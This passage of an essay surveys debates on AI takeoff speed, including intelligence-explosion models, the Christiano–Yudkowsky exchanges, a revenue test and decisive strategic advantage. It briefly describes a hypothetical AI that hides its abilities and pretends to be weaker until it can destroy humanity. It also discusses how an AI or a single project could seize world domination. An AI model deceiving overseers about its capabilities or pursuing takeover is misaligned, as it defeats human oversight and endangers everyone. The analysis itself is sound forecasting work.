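Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, for instance by designing better experiments, and whether progress accelerates depends on r. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments eventually limits research, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without end only if discoveries became easier to find over time. In that case human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

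They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, using 27 observations, one per company per year. They looked at how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed when wages rose relative to the price of compute. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying much more compute.

The result depended on how compute was measured. Counting raw compute gave an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that labour and compute could readily replace each other. Counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while models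 grew so large that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

Neither number is a good basis for a forecast. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most companies. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to all four companies in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though they were trying to measure the effect of that number. They warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

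The underlying question is whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If a test at one-thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, researchers can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one large one. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, but that such tests may reveal little about much larger models. A fixed advantage wouldn't remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version. To remove it, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

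Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. AI research suits this approach fairly well, because an AI can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. The approach would be less useful in subjects such as biology, where checking an idea may require a slow physical experiment.

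### Tasks that resist automation

The basic model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, their part can limit the overall speed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which questions the likelihood of an intelligence explosion, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that if nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. This would rule out endless acceleration, but tenfold is the same speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculated.

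The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. If people's share of the work falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up rises from 10-fold to 100-fold. In a model of this kind by Tadepalli, some human work always remains, but an intelligence explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough.

He separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks quickly and then has to wait for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Even very fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other, so an explosion needs both to improve quickly.

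Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return to research effort that must exceed 1. He estimated the return for efficiency by comparing growth in AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff at AI laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year. The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the distribution of human completion times in the evaluation organisation's task set, he calculated that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

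He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49% probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth.

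His favourable result for capability depends on the strong assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But an AI that can write software for a week might still be unable to choose which of two experiments to run, even if an expert could decide in ten minutes. AI would then quickly take over long but routine tasks, while a small amount of short, difficult work remained. His model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so meeting both conditions wouldn't answer the objection about compute.

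### How long each round takes

Even with unlimited researchers, a new AI system takes time to train. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. In the r = 1.5 example, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes about three weeks. A developer that needed three months to train each new system could match that pace only if every system were 16 times as efficient as the one before.

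Developers can improve a system without training a new one from scratch, such as by training it further or giving it better tools. More efficient training would also shorten each run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that long training runs and fixed compute will slow progress, but that plausible workarounds could still allow an explosion. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such methods can go.

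The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines the mathematics of this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where he calls the time needed to go once around the loop the "generation time". The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a developer has to build an improved system before it can contribute.

Ord proves that AI capability can grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes two years, the second takes one, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If every generation takes at least a week, at most about 200 fit into four years. Because each adds a finite amount, capability stays finite no matter how large the gains are.

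Growth could still be faster than exponential under this limit, and Ord does not present his result as reassuring. He thinks an explosion might have several phases. Progress would begin at the pace of human research, then accelerate as automation shortened each round. Once the rounds couldn't get much shorter, AI might improve at a steady but very high percentage rate until it approached some limit and levelled off. Even if automation only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring ten years' worth of progress.

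Improving the program through which an AI uses its tools can take seconds, while improving the main training process takes months and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades. The quickest improvements may soon run out if the slower ones don't keep pace, so Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long their training cycles take.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

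Thorstad targets the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks the claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Fast growth often ends early. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth that reached infinity by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

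He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put vastly more money and people into research, even as the productivity of that research fell 18-fold.

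The equation for r already includes diminishing returns, and Thorstad acknowledges that several models of intelligence growth do too. Chip researchers became less productive, but better chips didn't automatically supply more researchers. With automated AI research, better AI would supply them, and r above 1 means that the workforce grows fast enough to make up for the lost productivity. Whether diminishing returns would stop AI research from speeding itself up therefore depends on how large they are, which has to be measured.

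Thorstad's point about sustained growth is harder to answer. He criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for supporting a general claim about accelerating intelligence with one example, Alan Turing. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so his success is weak evidence about later progress. Estimates of r have a similar weakness. A value of 1.5 measured over the past decade doesn't show that r will still be above 1 after efficiency has risen another thousandfold. Ord argues mathematically that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

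Thorstad suggests software may already be close to the best possible, because people have long worked on search algorithms and neural networks. Recent progress makes this less convincing. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 the training needed to match the text-prediction performance of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Large gains were clearly still available in 2019, though this doesn't show how much improvement remains possible.

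Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, for example, exponential growth in compute has produced only linear gains in programs' ratings. But this conclusion depends on the scale. Ord explains that chess's Elo ratings are logarithmic, so each fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning. Chess programs whose ratings rose linearly therefore improved exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent. Nobody has shown which scale better represents intelligence or the ability to do AI research.

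Together, these objections make a long explosion through many orders of magnitude look much less certain than its supporters sometimes suggest. They are weaker against a shorter one. Two years of research at several times the present speed would not require endless growth and could still take AI well beyond human level.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

AI already contributes to its own improvement, but so do many other technologies. Engineers use computers to design better computers, for example. In a post published by METR (2026), the economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that people use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways, and that this has caused a lot of confusion. They and their co-authors propose a stricter test, self-sustaining acceleration, which requires that AI progress would keep speeding up even if developers hired no more people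 and bought no more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether this is happening. They measured AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and asked how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. They found that acceleration can sustain itself only if each point raises productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work suggest that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents became available. Over ten points, productivity would grow about fourfold at 15% per point and about 2.4-fold at 9%.

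By this estimate, the loop does not yet sustain itself. The 9% figure comes from reported gains among engineers, who may misjudge how much time AI saves them, and it covers only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the return has increased recently, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues, citing that work, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

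Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a weaker effect. It agrees that AI will become central to AI development and forecasts major social changes within a few years. But it argues that adding more agents and compute will bring more repetition and wasted work, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. In the model, this would mean a low λ, the exponent that measures duplicated effort.

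AI companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing data they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The efficiency data may be the most useful, since Tadepalli calculated that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of his model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

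Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not reach every kind of mental work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve AI, from the broad capabilities that matter across the economy. A system could get very good at speeding up training programs while improving much more slowly at managing a hospital or negotiating a contract. Its developer would see rapid progress, but customers might notice far less.

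## The case that weaker systems change the world first

Even if AI research speeds up sharply inside one company, the company's customers might notice little at first. Christiano thought they would notice a great deal, because weaker AI would already have changed their lives by then. His 2018 essay, which also proposed the four-year test for a slow takeoff, rests on two premises and a conclusion:

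1. A worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so someone builds it earlier.
2. AI slightly worse than human-level AI would have nearly as large an effect.
3. Human-level AI therefore arrives in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

Christiano imagined weaker systems raising economic growth to perhaps 50% a year, and stronger ones raising it to 100% some years later. If he is right, the world will have changed a great deal before superintelligence appears, contrary to what the bunker picture assumes. He complained that other people planned for a world that looked like 2018, except that one group was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome everyone else combined.

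He also gave a financial reason. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could probably have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the economy, and then made enormous profits for six months. Investors would have to overlook this opportunity for the stronger system to come first.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Yudkowsky denied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He pointed out that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples are about single winners, however, and Yudkowsky conceded that whole industries sometimes make money before they develop their most important product.

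### Chimpanzees and people

Christiano considers the difference between chimpanzees and people the best argument for a fast takeoff. Their brains are similar, but only people build nuclear power stations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to people. The first increase changed the world little, but the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. AI developers might likewise enlarge their models several times with modest results, then enlarge them once more and get something that can outcompete humanity.

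The article also applies the timing of human evolution to AI. Chimpanzee-like ancestors evolved into modern people in about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI research, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. Astral Codex Ten admits that this comparison is forced, since nothing suggests that each stage takes the same share of the total time in AI as in evolution.

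Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in their own surroundings, not for doing science, so it could leave them bad at science even if a few simple changes would have made them much better. AI developers want useful systems and would make such changes as soon as they found them. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales would leap when the chief executive noticed, but few companies care so little about profit that they would make this mistake.

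Yudkowsky answered that evolution was not trying to produce nuclear engineers when it produced people, either. It selected human ancestors for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains were general enough for nuclear engineering. He thought this showed that, for some designs, a small change opens up many fields at once. He accepted that developers aiming for generality might follow a different path from evolution, but thought Christiano was assuming that the path would be smooth.

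Differences between people are harder for Christiano to explain. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was about the same size as anyone else's, but he was far better at science than most people. Evolution came closer to selecting for technical skill in humans than in chimpanzees, so the lack of selection for that skill explains less of this gap.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the argument covers only a few of the relevant factors. That small shift seems about right. Human evolution shows that a sudden gain in generality is possible, but it is a single case and gives little evidence of how likely such a gain is when thousands of engineers are already looking for one.

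### A missing insight

Progress could also be abrupt if human-level AI depends on one insight that nobody has had yet. Yudkowsky again relies mostly on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, but he also gives examples from technology. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He also cites DeepMind's AlphaGo, which broke the trend in computer Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected.

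Christiano thinks technologies rarely depend heavily on one idea, and that AI applications have done so less than most. A research team's results may improve overnight when someone tells it about a standard technique. He expects this to keep happening to individual teams, but not to the best systems, whose developers have already made the easy improvements. He attributes the jump in computer Go to a large laboratory entering a field where a single programmer could previously set the record, and he thinks the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expects the AI industry to have spent trillions of dollars on research by the time AI approaches human level, which would leave much less room for a newcomer to leap ahead.

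This reply depends on how one defines a field. If balloons and airships count, many people were working on flight when the Wright brothers began, but far fewer were working on powered aeroplanes. After any breakthrough, someone could define the field narrowly enough to say that hardly anyone had been working on it. Christiano's rule is useful for forecasting only if people agree on the definition beforehand. AI research as a whole is now very crowded, but an unfashionable approach might not be.

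### A threshold of generality

A related objection is that AI might be of limited use until it is general enough to learn almost anything, and might then improve very quickly. Christiano expects AI to cross such a threshold early, because if generality is very valuable, developers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it. The first general systems would then be much weaker than people in other ways, and would need years of improvement before they transformed the world.

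Yudkowsky agreed that the first general AI will probably be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he saw no reason why the improvement should take years, since an exciting result would attract money and someone might soon run the same system with 100 times as much compute. The first general AI might also have abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing code, doing exact arithmetic, learning from enormous data sets and inspecting its own program.

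Christiano's conclusion requires a kind of AI that is general enough to double the world economy in four years but can't quickly lead to something much stronger. Yudkowsky thought this was an oddly specific thing to expect. Christiano could answer that any stage in a gradual process is just as specific, and that systems that keep getting more useful will at some point be useful enough to have that effect. They therefore disagree about how long AI would stay at that stage, and in 2021 neither had a measurement that could settle it.

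### Self-improvement and the reactor

Christiano answers the argument from self-improvement by saying that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. At some point, AI will make the whole field of AI research twice as fast. Doubling the speed again might take six months, then three months, and so on. He argued that if one system could rise to superintelligence in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would have got there first.

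Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't work like this, and again used the nuclear reactor as his example. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits each split causes. Two almost identical reactors could have factors of 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the reaction in the first would have shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while the reaction in the second would have grown about 22,000-fold.

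In the example, a tiny difference in design eventually makes an enormous difference in results, but how soon depends on the length of each round. In a reactor, 10,000 rounds can pass quickly because each takes a small fraction of a second. If an AI system took a week to produce a slightly better successor, 10,000 rounds would take about 190 years. AI that had only just crossed the threshold would improve slowly at first, much as Christiano expects. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires very short rounds or gains per round much larger than 0.1%.

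Christiano did describe one way self-improvement could cause an abrupt takeoff. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, the potential gains would build up. A hard takeoff would then be very likely once they changed their minds.

### Jumps in past technology

Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his claim that worse versions of a technology come first and have nearly as large an effect. Explosives are usually compared by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of them. This figure rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 in 1945. Grace (2015) estimated that the jump equaled around 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* gives a later estimate of about 7,000 years.

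Nuclear weapons were also very expensive, and AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. An economist looking only at prices might have seen nothing unusual in 1945, even though a single aircraft could now destroy a city. Such evidence can support either side, depending on whether AI's important effect is on the economy or on the balance of power.

AI Impacts examined 37 historical trends in technology to find out how common such jumps are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 15 clear cases, of which ten brought more than a century of progress at once and five brought between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from a trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too unclear for the departures to be remarkable. The researchers were looking for jumps, so these figures don't show how often jumps occur in ordinary technologies.

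Several of the ten events had little practical effect. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. In both cases, the builders got an extraordinary result on one measure by accepting poor results on others.

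The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, is closer to what Christiano has in mind. It was a huge jump on one measure but still not very useful. It cut the time for a short message from over a week to hours, but it needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable stopped working after about a month, and nobody completed a successful replacement for eight years.

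Aeroplanes fit Yudkowsky's view better. Their speed increased for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When two pilots flew across without stopping in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. Grace notes that intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957, cutting the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. Someone who had compared trends in rockets and aircraft could have predicted that jump. Similarly, AI might get steadily better at each part of a job but be unable to do the job alone until it can do every part. It might then do the job much faster than a person.

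Christiano said that he would find a fast takeoff quite convincing if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be a sudden jump. Grace lists four features that may have contributed to the nuclear jump:

- The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy.
- The project to build them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives.
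- Scientists understood that they were possible only when they were already worth a huge effort.
- A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material.

AI developers already spend far more than $23 billion, so a sudden rise in spending is less likely to cause a jump than it was in 1945. The closest parallel would be a new method that nobody has tried at scale but that is worth a vast investment as soon as people understand it.

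### The search for a bet in 2021

In a conversation in September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a prediction they disagreed on, so that events could show who was right. They had little success. Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth until the end, so he can agree with Christiano about almost every year before it.

Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth partly because of regulation. By 2021, he said, researchers could design a vaccine in a day, and official approval took most of the remaining time. He argued that smarter AI would not speed up approval or make it legal to build more houses. He thought an AI company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but that its AI might end the world a few years before officials would have allowed the car to be sold. Christiano answered that some countries would surely let AI help build factories, robots and power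 lines, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse. Yudkowsky replied with the example of open borders, which every developed country refuses.

Deception could also hold down the growth figures. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that wants to destroy humanity but can't yet. Its best strategy is to pretend to be weaker than it is, so the economy would grow more slowly than its real abilities would allow until it no longer needed to hide them.

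Christiano and Yudkowsky considered betting on Codex, a coding assistant that OpenAI had recently introduced. Christiano predicted that its revenue would start below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved enormously in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet that anything other than Christiano's forecast would happen. Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would be above or below some number, since he was the one who would be surprised by a sudden jump. They also considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before AI caused a catastrophe. Christiano thought this was very likely and Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only after the world had ended.

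By the end of the conversation, Christiano had concluded that Yudkowsky did not expect a company to come from nowhere and earn a great deal of money, though he thought an AI able to end the world might come from nowhere. This removed most of the predictions they could have tested. Christiano said Yudkowsky should then stop claiming that earlier events had proved him right. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't make Yudkowsky's view false. It means ordinary events provide little evidence for or against that view.

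### Christiano's changing odds

Christiano argues for a slow takeoff but is not certain of it. His probability of a fast takeoff rose from about 30% in 2018 to 40–50% in his later reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, because he thought the economic output of general AI was already more than tripling each year, which is the boundary between slow and fast takeoff.

Several of his reasons point towards a slower takeoff than that growth rate implies. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that AI would need people for the longer tasks enough to make the takeoff clearly slow. The supply of computers and experiments would grow more slowly than the supply of AI workers. Investment had also been rising rapidly, and that rise would be harder to sustain once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

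Other reasons point the opposite way. Few people work on AI research, but AI companies could assign half their AI workers to it. Progress would then accelerate when AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. He also expected each additional AI worker to become more valuable as AI approached human level, which would speed up growth and attract more investment.

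Christiano did not move towards Yudkowsky's picture. His probability for a truly abrupt jump, which he compared to teleportation, had fallen below 10%.

### The revenue test

In 2023, Christiano proposed a way to compare the two views before a takeoff. He asked how much general AI systems would earn each year before growth became explosive. On the slow view, they would earn tens of trillions of dollars. Supporters of the fast view expected less but had not said how much less. Christiano suggested a range from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, just short of the slow view's figure.

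He then spread the fast view's probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, so each of the six tenfold increases in the range has a probability of one-sixth. Four of them lie below $100 billion. On the fast view, there was therefore only a one-third chance that AI would earn that much before takeoff, while on the slow view it was certain to. Reaching $100 billion favours the slow view by a factor of 3, so someone who had considered the two equally likely should now give the slow view 75%.

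Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023 and reach $10 billion within two or three years. It has grown faster than that. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its CFO (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*).

The latest revenue figures are higher but unconfirmed. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relied on unnamed sources. That figure warrants caution because The Business Times (August 2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, gave a much lower one less than seven weeks earlier. For Anthropic, Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, cited a single source for the end of July. Together, the latest figures for the two companies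 come to about $135 billion a year.

| Yearly revenue | Basis | Share of the range used up | Factor favouring the slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Christiano's guess for 2023 | 33% | 1.5 |
| $20 billion | OpenAI alone in 2025, from its finance chief | 55% | 2.2 |
| $100 billion | Christiano's example | 67% | 3.0 |
| $135 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, unconfirmed | 69% | 3.2 |
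| $1 trillion | Not yet reached | 83% | 6.0 |

The doubt about OpenAI's revenue hardly affects the result. Using the August figure of $40 billion would make the total $105 billion and leave the factor at about 3. The total leaves out other companies, such as Google, but including them would not change the factor much either, because even doubling the revenue would use up only another 5% of the range.

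The upper limit of the fast view's range matters more. Christiano acknowledged that, strictly speaking, the slow view might require AI to earn about $100 trillion a year. If the range extends that far, $135 billion favours the slow view by a factor of only 2.4.

One might also object that the test can never favour the fast view while revenue keeps rising. Christiano accepted this and compared it to a disagreement between Alice, who thinks the world will end in exactly one year, and Bob, who thinks it could end at any time during the year. Each day that passes without a disaster can only make Bob's view less likely.

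### Byrnes's reply

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejected the prediction that Christiano had attributed to him. Byrnes expects less than two years to pass between people widely knowing how human-level AI works and the arrival of radically superhuman AI. But he doesn't think large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, are an early form of that AI, so his view of takeoff implies nothing about how much they will earn. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which nobody faults for not predicting how quickly a radioactive substance will decay.

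Byrnes defines human-level AI by its ability to work out things it doesn't already know. In 2023, he thought language models were very good at combining ideas people had already had, but had little ability to invent new concepts or correct inconsistencies in old ones. If they did so repeatedly, he thought, their errors would soon send them off course. He expected a later kind of AI to do this reliably, build on each discovery, and continue without people. Progress would then be abrupt, because systems that couldn't sustain the process would be followed by one that could. He expected language models to level off as assistants to skilled people, though he said he could be completely wrong.

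Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed is partly a claim about existing AI. If language models transformed the world before Byrnes's new kind of AI appeared, that would be a slow takeoff, whatever one called the models. Byrnes must therefore expect their effect to stop growing before that point. Christiano asked whether Byrnes was certain that it would stop between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and if so, why there.

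Byrnes suggested that they might become about as important as the internet or the car. He also argued that the early part of the test was too easy. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and people had used poor automatic translation since the 1990s, so anyone should have expected AI to earn at least $1 billion. Passing that mark was no evidence for the controversial claim that AI would earn $100 trillion. Yudkowsky's comments support this point, since in 2021 he listed a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI romantic companions among the things the world might see within ten years without human-level AI.

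Christiano replied that it had not been obvious that systems trained to imitate human writing could handle customer support or help software engineers. He had raised his probability from 25% to 50% that larger versions of these systems would soon transform the world.

Christiano is right that Byrnes has to expect some limit, but the factor of 3 depends, as Byrnes says, on where people who expect a fast takeoff would have put that limit. If they had always expected it to fall between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, revenue of $135 billion would be no evidence against them. The test mainly counts against the version of the fast view in which AI earns very little until a small team makes a breakthrough. A takeoff can no longer start from the Omegas' world, where people could buy only narrow AI on launch day.

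How well AI systems do research is more relevant to what Byrnes expects than how much revenue they earn. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can finish AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. To finish such tasks, a system has to notice and correct at least some of its own mistakes, which makes Byrnes's description of language models less convincing than it was in 2023. But these results don't show that the systems can keep building on their own discoveries indefinitely.

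The speed of AI revenue growth also complicates Christiano's conclusion. Revenue rose from $1 billion to $135 billion in about three years, or roughly fivefold a year. If that continued, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and $84 trillion in 2030. AI would pass every level that the slow view predicts, but so quickly that the takeoff would probably count as fast by Christiano's test. The takeoff would be slow only if growth eased before AI became a large part of the economy, as he thinks it may when investment becomes harder to increase.

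For now, $135 billion is a little over 0.1% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Christiano recognised that the fast view would be compatible with rising revenue if human-level AI arrived within a few years, before existing AI had time to become very large. If human-level AI arrived in 2027, millions of people would already be using AI at work, but nearly all economic output would still come from other sources.

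## Whether one project could stay far ahead in secret

Even if millions of people use AI at work when human-level AI arrives, they may not be using the strongest system. A company can sell one model and keep a better one for its own research. For the bunker picture to hold, the better system also has to stay far ahead of every rival's for long enough to change who holds power.

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises the chapter of his book that discusses it.

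Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff favours a single leader. In the historical races he considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before a rival six months behind has begun, whereas in a ten-year takeoff the two overlap almost throughout. Even if they overlap, the leader might win, because accelerating progress can leave a close runner-up far behind at the moment the leader reaches superintelligence.

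A very capable AI doesn't automatically give anyone this kind of lead. Grace points out that copies of one system could together outproduce humanity while working for many different owners, since new technology usually has many owners. Readers of her summary argued over whether Spain's conquests in the Americas are a precedent. Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men, but epidemics and local rebels helped them. Years later, Kokotajlo joined the discussion and said he thought the rebels made the comparison better, because an AI might also win by advising one human faction against another.

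In a dissent in the same summary, Christiano argued that a small group with better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and that it usually sells or leases the technology because wide use makes it worth more. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that the team would only have to defeat the world's armies, or steal faster than the economy grew. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it.

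His figure depends on the size of the team. A developer that spends $100 billion a year needs only a 100-fold rise in productivity to match a $1 billion team that has become 10,000 times as productive. The growth of AI companies has therefore made a decisive advantage easier to imagine, though a company that large is much harder to keep secret.

A slower takeoff might also produce a single winner. Kokotajlo (2019) argued for this by analogy with historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but later added a note saying that the original argument contained a big mistake.

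### The debate of 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a long series of blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would grow inside one small project or across many firms that trade parts and ideas. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's central claim that one AI will probably become far smarter than anything else around it within weeks or hours, and could then produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

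Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help improve each other and which keeps the best versions to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He thought few investors would believe such a plan, and gave the example of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. Yet it never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

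Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. Suppose a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance. Making it 50% better improves the team by 2.5%, which may be too little to lead to another improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the team's performance, the same change improves the team by 25%. Engelbart could make it easier to edit a sentence, but he couldn't improve the brain that thought of it. An AI that did the thinking could keep most of its gains inside the project.

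Hanson also looked at how unequal earlier transitions had been. The small population that first had modern human brains replaced almost all its competitors. The transition to farming was less one-sided, because locals had time to copy it. In the regions Hanson cited, invading farmers supplied about 20–50% of the later population. Western Europe, where industry began, had about 18% of the world's people in 1500 and only about 4% when he was writing, although it gained much more in wealth. He expected AI to continue this trend toward less unequal transitions, because information now spreads more easily and firms depend more on each other.

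Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what intelligence is. Hanson compared a mind to a city, with many parts that improve gradually, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a single machine that someone could redesign. In a later reply to Bostrom, quoted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), Hanson argued that intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it."

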